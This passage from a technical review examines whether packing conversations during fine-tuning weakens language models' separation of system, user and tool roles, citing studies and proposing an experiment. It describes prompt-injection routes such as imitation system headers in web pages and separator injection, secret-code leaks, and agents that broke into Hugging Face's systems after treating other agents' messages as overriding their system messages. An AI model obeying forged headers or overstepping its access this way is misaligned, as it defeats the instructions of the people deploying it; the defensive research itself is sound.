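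### Messages attributed to the wrong speaker

Concatenate-and-cut often starts a sequence in the middle of a message. The role tag is then in the previous sequence, so the model can infer who is speaking only from the style of the text. A boundary mask doesn't help, because the missing tag isn't in the sequence. If every message has 200 tokens, a sequence opens with about 100 untagged tokens on average. That is 2.4% of a sequence of 4,096 tokens and 0.08% of one with 131,072. This is probably too little to explain why models rely so heavily on style, since correctly tagged text also teaches them to associate style with role.

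Over many packs, unmasked packing could also make the assistant tag weaker evidence that the same speaker wrote an earlier message and the next reply. When the pirate conversation comes before the cat conversation, the pirate's replies have the same tag as the cat's, but the model has to learn not to continue in the pirate's voice. Unmasked models attend to unrelated text, but nobody has tested whether this makes them worse at recognizing their own messages.

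It is also unclear how many role failures involve mistaking who is speaking. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used three models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. A model could overlook an instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly and then break the rule anyway. The second category includes mistaking the speaker, missing the conflict, and ranking the roles incorrectly, so the published totals don't show how often models mistook the speaker.

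In most of its failures on safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out which instruction to follow but then didn't follow it. In one example from the study, a model noted in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while turning its instructions into pseudocode. Packing is unlikely to explain such a failure, because the model had already identified the right instruction.

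### User text that overrides the system message

If packs have no mask and some chats have no system message, a question often follows a system message that doesn't apply to it. Suppose nothing marks the start of a new chat, and after each exchange there is an 80% chance that the same chat continues. After eight exchanges, the system message still applies in 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of cases. A model that learned this pattern would give its system message less weight as a conversation went on.

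Kariyappa and Suh measured a steeper decline in Gemma-4-31B. The system message required answers in English, and the last user message asked for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. When asked directly, it still detected the conflict almost every time, so it could read the system message but no longer gave it enough weight. Learned discounting could cause this, but so could training on ordinary long conversations, in which the latest request is usually the one to answer.

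A boundary between messages can have a similar effect by itself. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models short, contradictory instructions. When two instructions were in one user message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. That share was only 23 to 63% when the instructions were in separate user messages. In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that an extra user marker between two harmless questions led models to favor the later one.

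Unmasked packing could teach a model that a new message makes earlier text less relevant. But packed chats normally have an assistant's reply between user messages. These tests left out that reply, so the habit would have to generalize to consecutive user messages. Li, Wang and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that chat training teaches models to give one response per turn and gives them little practice with several tasks at once.

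Role failures can occur even when a model is pretrained with a boundary mask. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system's constraint in only 10% of conflicts, although every model followed at least 94% of constraints when there was no conflict. Meta used a boundary mask when pretraining Llama 3, but packing during fine-tuning could still have contributed to the failure.

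Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that Llama followed the first constraint 29 points less often when it was in the system message than when both constraints were in one user message. They interpret this as the system role having negative authority. But moving the first constraint to the system message also puts a message boundary between the two constraints, and Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that this boundary could account for much of the gap.

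Laddha and colleagues kept the boundary in place when they compared the roles. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a policy at the start took precedence less often when it was in the system message than when it was identical labeled text in a user message. Every model showed this drop, which ranged from 6 to 49 points. However, the templates also put the tool descriptions next to the policy in the system or developer message. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no task tools, so the system role itself may not be the cause.

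Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised Llama's system compliance on four conflicts from 13% to 53% by editing its activations, which suggests that the model can sometimes use the system role even when it normally doesn't. In two of the conflicts, though, the edit worked in one arrangement and failed when the constraints swapped places, so it may have favored one kind of answer. Only the other two are good evidence that it favored the system.

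### Retrieved text that poses as another speaker

In an unmasked pack, nearly every system message comes after an unrelated conversation, and the model should drop the earlier instructions and follow the new ones. It could therefore learn that a system header anywhere starts a new conversation. It might then treat an imitation header in a web page as a real system message.

Edelman and colleagues have measured the last part of this chain and found that imitation markers do mislead models. It is conjecture that unmasked packing makes these markers more effective. For that to happen, the model would have to confuse the genuine special tokens used in packing with an imitation that usually reaches it as ordinary text. It would also have to accept a new header with no end-of-text token before it, even though that token separates the chats in the unmasked packs that *Quantifying the Utility of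 User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes. A model that treats text as a new chat only after a genuine end-of-text token would be fairly safe if the provider's software keeps that token out of untrusted text.

A model can also give text too much authority without mistaking its source. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some of these agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override their system messages. A model could make that mistake even if it knew who sent each message.

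### Two opposite predictions

Unmasked packing might instead improve role separation. It scatters system messages through the sequence, so the model can't identify them by position and may learn to rely more on role tags.

The *fresh-start prediction* is that unmasked packing makes models more vulnerable to forged headers, because they learn that a new header cancels earlier instructions. The *tag-reliance prediction* is that unmasked packing improves role separation, because models learn to recognize system text by its tag. Both could be partly right, since a model might give a genuine late system message its proper authority and also be more likely to follow a convincing forgery.

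Tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a role tag can affect which instruction a model follows even when the tag comes late. Laddha and colleagues put the policy after the competing instruction. The models followed the policy in about 88% of conflicts when it was in a developer message, but in only 54% or 63%, depending on the model, when the same labeled text was in a user message. This fits both predictions, but it doesn't show that packing was responsible, because OpenAI trained these models to rank developers above users.

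The result also complicates Ye and colleagues' finding that a probe barely registered a tagged system message at token 100 in gpt-oss-20b. Models may treat developer messages differently from system messages, or the probe may miss a signal that affects behavior.

### Rival explanations

Role failures can develop without packing. Style and role coincide in ordinary chats whether the developer pads or packs, and Wang and colleagues' models learned their shortcuts from data that was almost certainly unpacked. Packing might still strengthen these shortcuts.

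Conflicts between roles are also rare in ordinary chats, and even specialized datasets lack some kinds. Chen and colleagues distinguish goals, which state what to do, from constraints, which limit how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA, so they generated 9,544 examples. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user asks it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message.

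Conflict resistance is performance with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. Training on the new examples raised it by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B on four benchmarks that included tool use and six languages. Adding the examples to 6,306 existing pairs raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points, respectively, compared with training on the existing pairs alone.

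The data's design helps explain why the training worked. Instructions appear in both orders, so which of two instructions takes priority can change between examples, and the wording alone doesn't determine which one to follow. The model could still use position, because the system message always comes first. The results show that more conflicts help, but not that the model learned to use the tags.

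Fine-tuning usually leaves user text out of the loss, but this is a weaker explanation for role failures because models can still learn what that text means. *EKLAV* (2026), which trains models on answers without training them to copy the reasoning before them, explains how. Later answer tokens attend to the excluded tokens, so errors in the answer can still change how the model processes those tokens. Including user text in the loss might even strengthen the link between style and role, because it would train the model to write user-like text after a user tag.

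Wang and colleagues suggest that special chat markers are too rare in pretraining to become strong signals. This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues' gains from a small dataset suggest that fine-tuning can make up for much of the weakness. Sometimes the template is a more direct cause of role failures. Gemma 3 27B, for example, has no separate system role, and its template puts system text in the user's turn. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, the system channel made almost no difference to that model.

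Model size may matter too. The smallest Gemma 4 model tested showed no clear system authority, while the largest followed a constraint 45 points more often when it came from the system than in the same-message control. If Google packed the training data for the whole family in the same way, packing alone can't explain that difference.

### What hierarchy training achieves

Some of the largest improvements come from training models directly on conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Each task had a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program could check whether the model followed it. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with this instruction and revised them after seeing which ones worked, so the attacks became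 harder to resist as GPT-5-Mini improved.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, another injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |

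The human attackers could refine their attempts, and they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The perfect score on the internal test came from a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. The improved model also lost some general quality, as its win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%.

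With hierarchy training, the average failure rate on the 16 benchmarks fell from 15.9% to 5.9%, so a change in packing could lower the trained model's rate by at most another 5.9 points. The drop doesn't show how much packing contributed to the original failures, because hierarchy training could correct a habit that packing had caused.

Packing's typical effect on roles is probably small compared with the effect of training on conflicts. Masking changed general benchmark scores by only about one point in KORMo's pretraining tests. But Dong and colleagues' census test shows that the effect on a particular ability can be much larger.

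### A proposed experiment

A decisive experiment would change only how conversations share a sequence during training. The design below is a proposal for such an experiment.

Researchers would fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter base model on about 70,000 whole conversations with a new chat template. Nine in ten would have a system message, so that position would be a useful but imperfect cue. An end-of-text token would close every conversation. There would be five arrangements:

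- padding, with one conversation per sequence
- masked packing with restarting position numbers
- masked packing with continuous position numbers
- unmasked packing with restarting position numbers
- unmasked packing with continuous position numbers

Each arrangement would use three datasets, in which 0%, 5% and 50% of conversations have several turns. Five runs of each combination would make 75 runs.

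For a given share of multi-turn data, every arrangement would use the same 128 conversations in each update and average the loss over the same answer tokens, so the number of updates, the real tokens per update and the learning rate would match. With rotary position encoding, padding and both kinds of masked packing should produce nearly the same model. A larger difference would point to a software error or rounding problems.

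The table gives the predicted effect of unmasked packing relative to masked packing. *Discounting* means that the model learns to treat earlier text as if it no longer applies, and *tag dilution* means that the assistant tag becomes weaker evidence of who wrote a message.

| Outcome | Fresh start | Tag reliance | Discounting | Tag dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores an imitation system header in a tool result | worse | better | same | same |
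| Follows a system instruction after a shift in its position numbers | same | better | same | same |
| Follows the system message after eight harmless exchanges | same | same | worse | same |
| Recognizes its own earlier messages | same | better | same | worse |

If packing doesn't affect roles, all four outcomes should stay the same. Role probes could show whether the model's internal representations change along with its behavior, but the choice between the hypotheses should be based on the behavioral tests.

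The other two variables would help separate the explanations. Discounting should weaken as the share of multi-turn conversations grows, because these conversations teach the model that earlier text often still applies. The model should rely on tags most when position numbers are continuous. If the numbers restart without a mask, every system message appears to be near the start of the pack, so the model can use the position shortcut again.

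With 1,000 prompts per test and five runs of each kind, the experiment could detect differences of about three points if repeated runs give similar results. Wang and colleagues' *Packing Analysis* reports 0.165 updates per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. At that rate, the paper's 1,964 updates with padding would take about 3.3 hours, ten times the total of 1,189 seconds it lists. All 75 runs would take about ten days on the same hardware, which is manageable.

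This experiment would test only fine-tuning. Repeating it on two base models that differ only in whether pretraining used a mask would show whether earlier training matters too.

### Precautions for fine-tuning

Developers can avoid the clearest risks without waiting for that experiment, most simply by keeping conversations whole. In *Packing Analysis*, greedy packing beat random packing on IFEval every time, although cuts may not be the only reason. *K2-V2* cut no conversations in fine-tuning but skipped examples that were too long. Anyone who copies this approach should check that it doesn't remove most of the long system messages.

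A boundary mask is a sensible default for unrelated chats. *OPT-IML* (2022), a report on fine-tuning Meta's OPT models to follow instructions, attributes better stability and performance to masking. Dong and colleagues' census result is a stronger reason to use a mask, though *GenCLS++* shows that masking can make examples in a prompt less useful.

Two quick checks can reveal whether the mask works. Changing the first conversation in a pack should not affect the model's predictions for the second, apart from rounding. This check can catch leaks through attention, convolutions or recurrent layers. Changing a conversation's system message should affect the predictions for its reply. This check would catch the error described in *Compass-v3*, where the mask hid earlier turns of the same conversation.

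Separate end-of-turn and end-of-text tokens help prevent that error. The loss should also include the end-of-turn token after each reply, so that the model learns to stop.

If a dataset contains only one-turn chats, adding a few longer conversations takes little effort. In *Packing Analysis*, a 5% share of longer conversations was enough to restore the lost math performance, but the experiment didn't test roles.

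Short replies may need more weight in the loss. *Megrez2 Technical Report* describes averaging the loss within each turn, so that a long essay doesn't outweigh a brief refusal. The report says this improved accuracy in conversations with many turns but gives no separate figures for the change.

Developers who want better role separation should train on conflicting instructions, swap instructions between roles, and sometimes put neutral text before the main system instruction. Chen and colleagues' results support the first step, and Wang and colleagues' role experiments support the other two. The data should also include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. When Guo and colleagues left these out, the average score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

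Telling a model which role has priority is a poor substitute for this training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier tests in which stating the priority helped little when instructions conflicted. Developers should test the finished model with the same instruction in different roles and positions. They should also repeat these tests after several harmless exchanges, because Gemma-4-31B failed much more often as the conversation grew.
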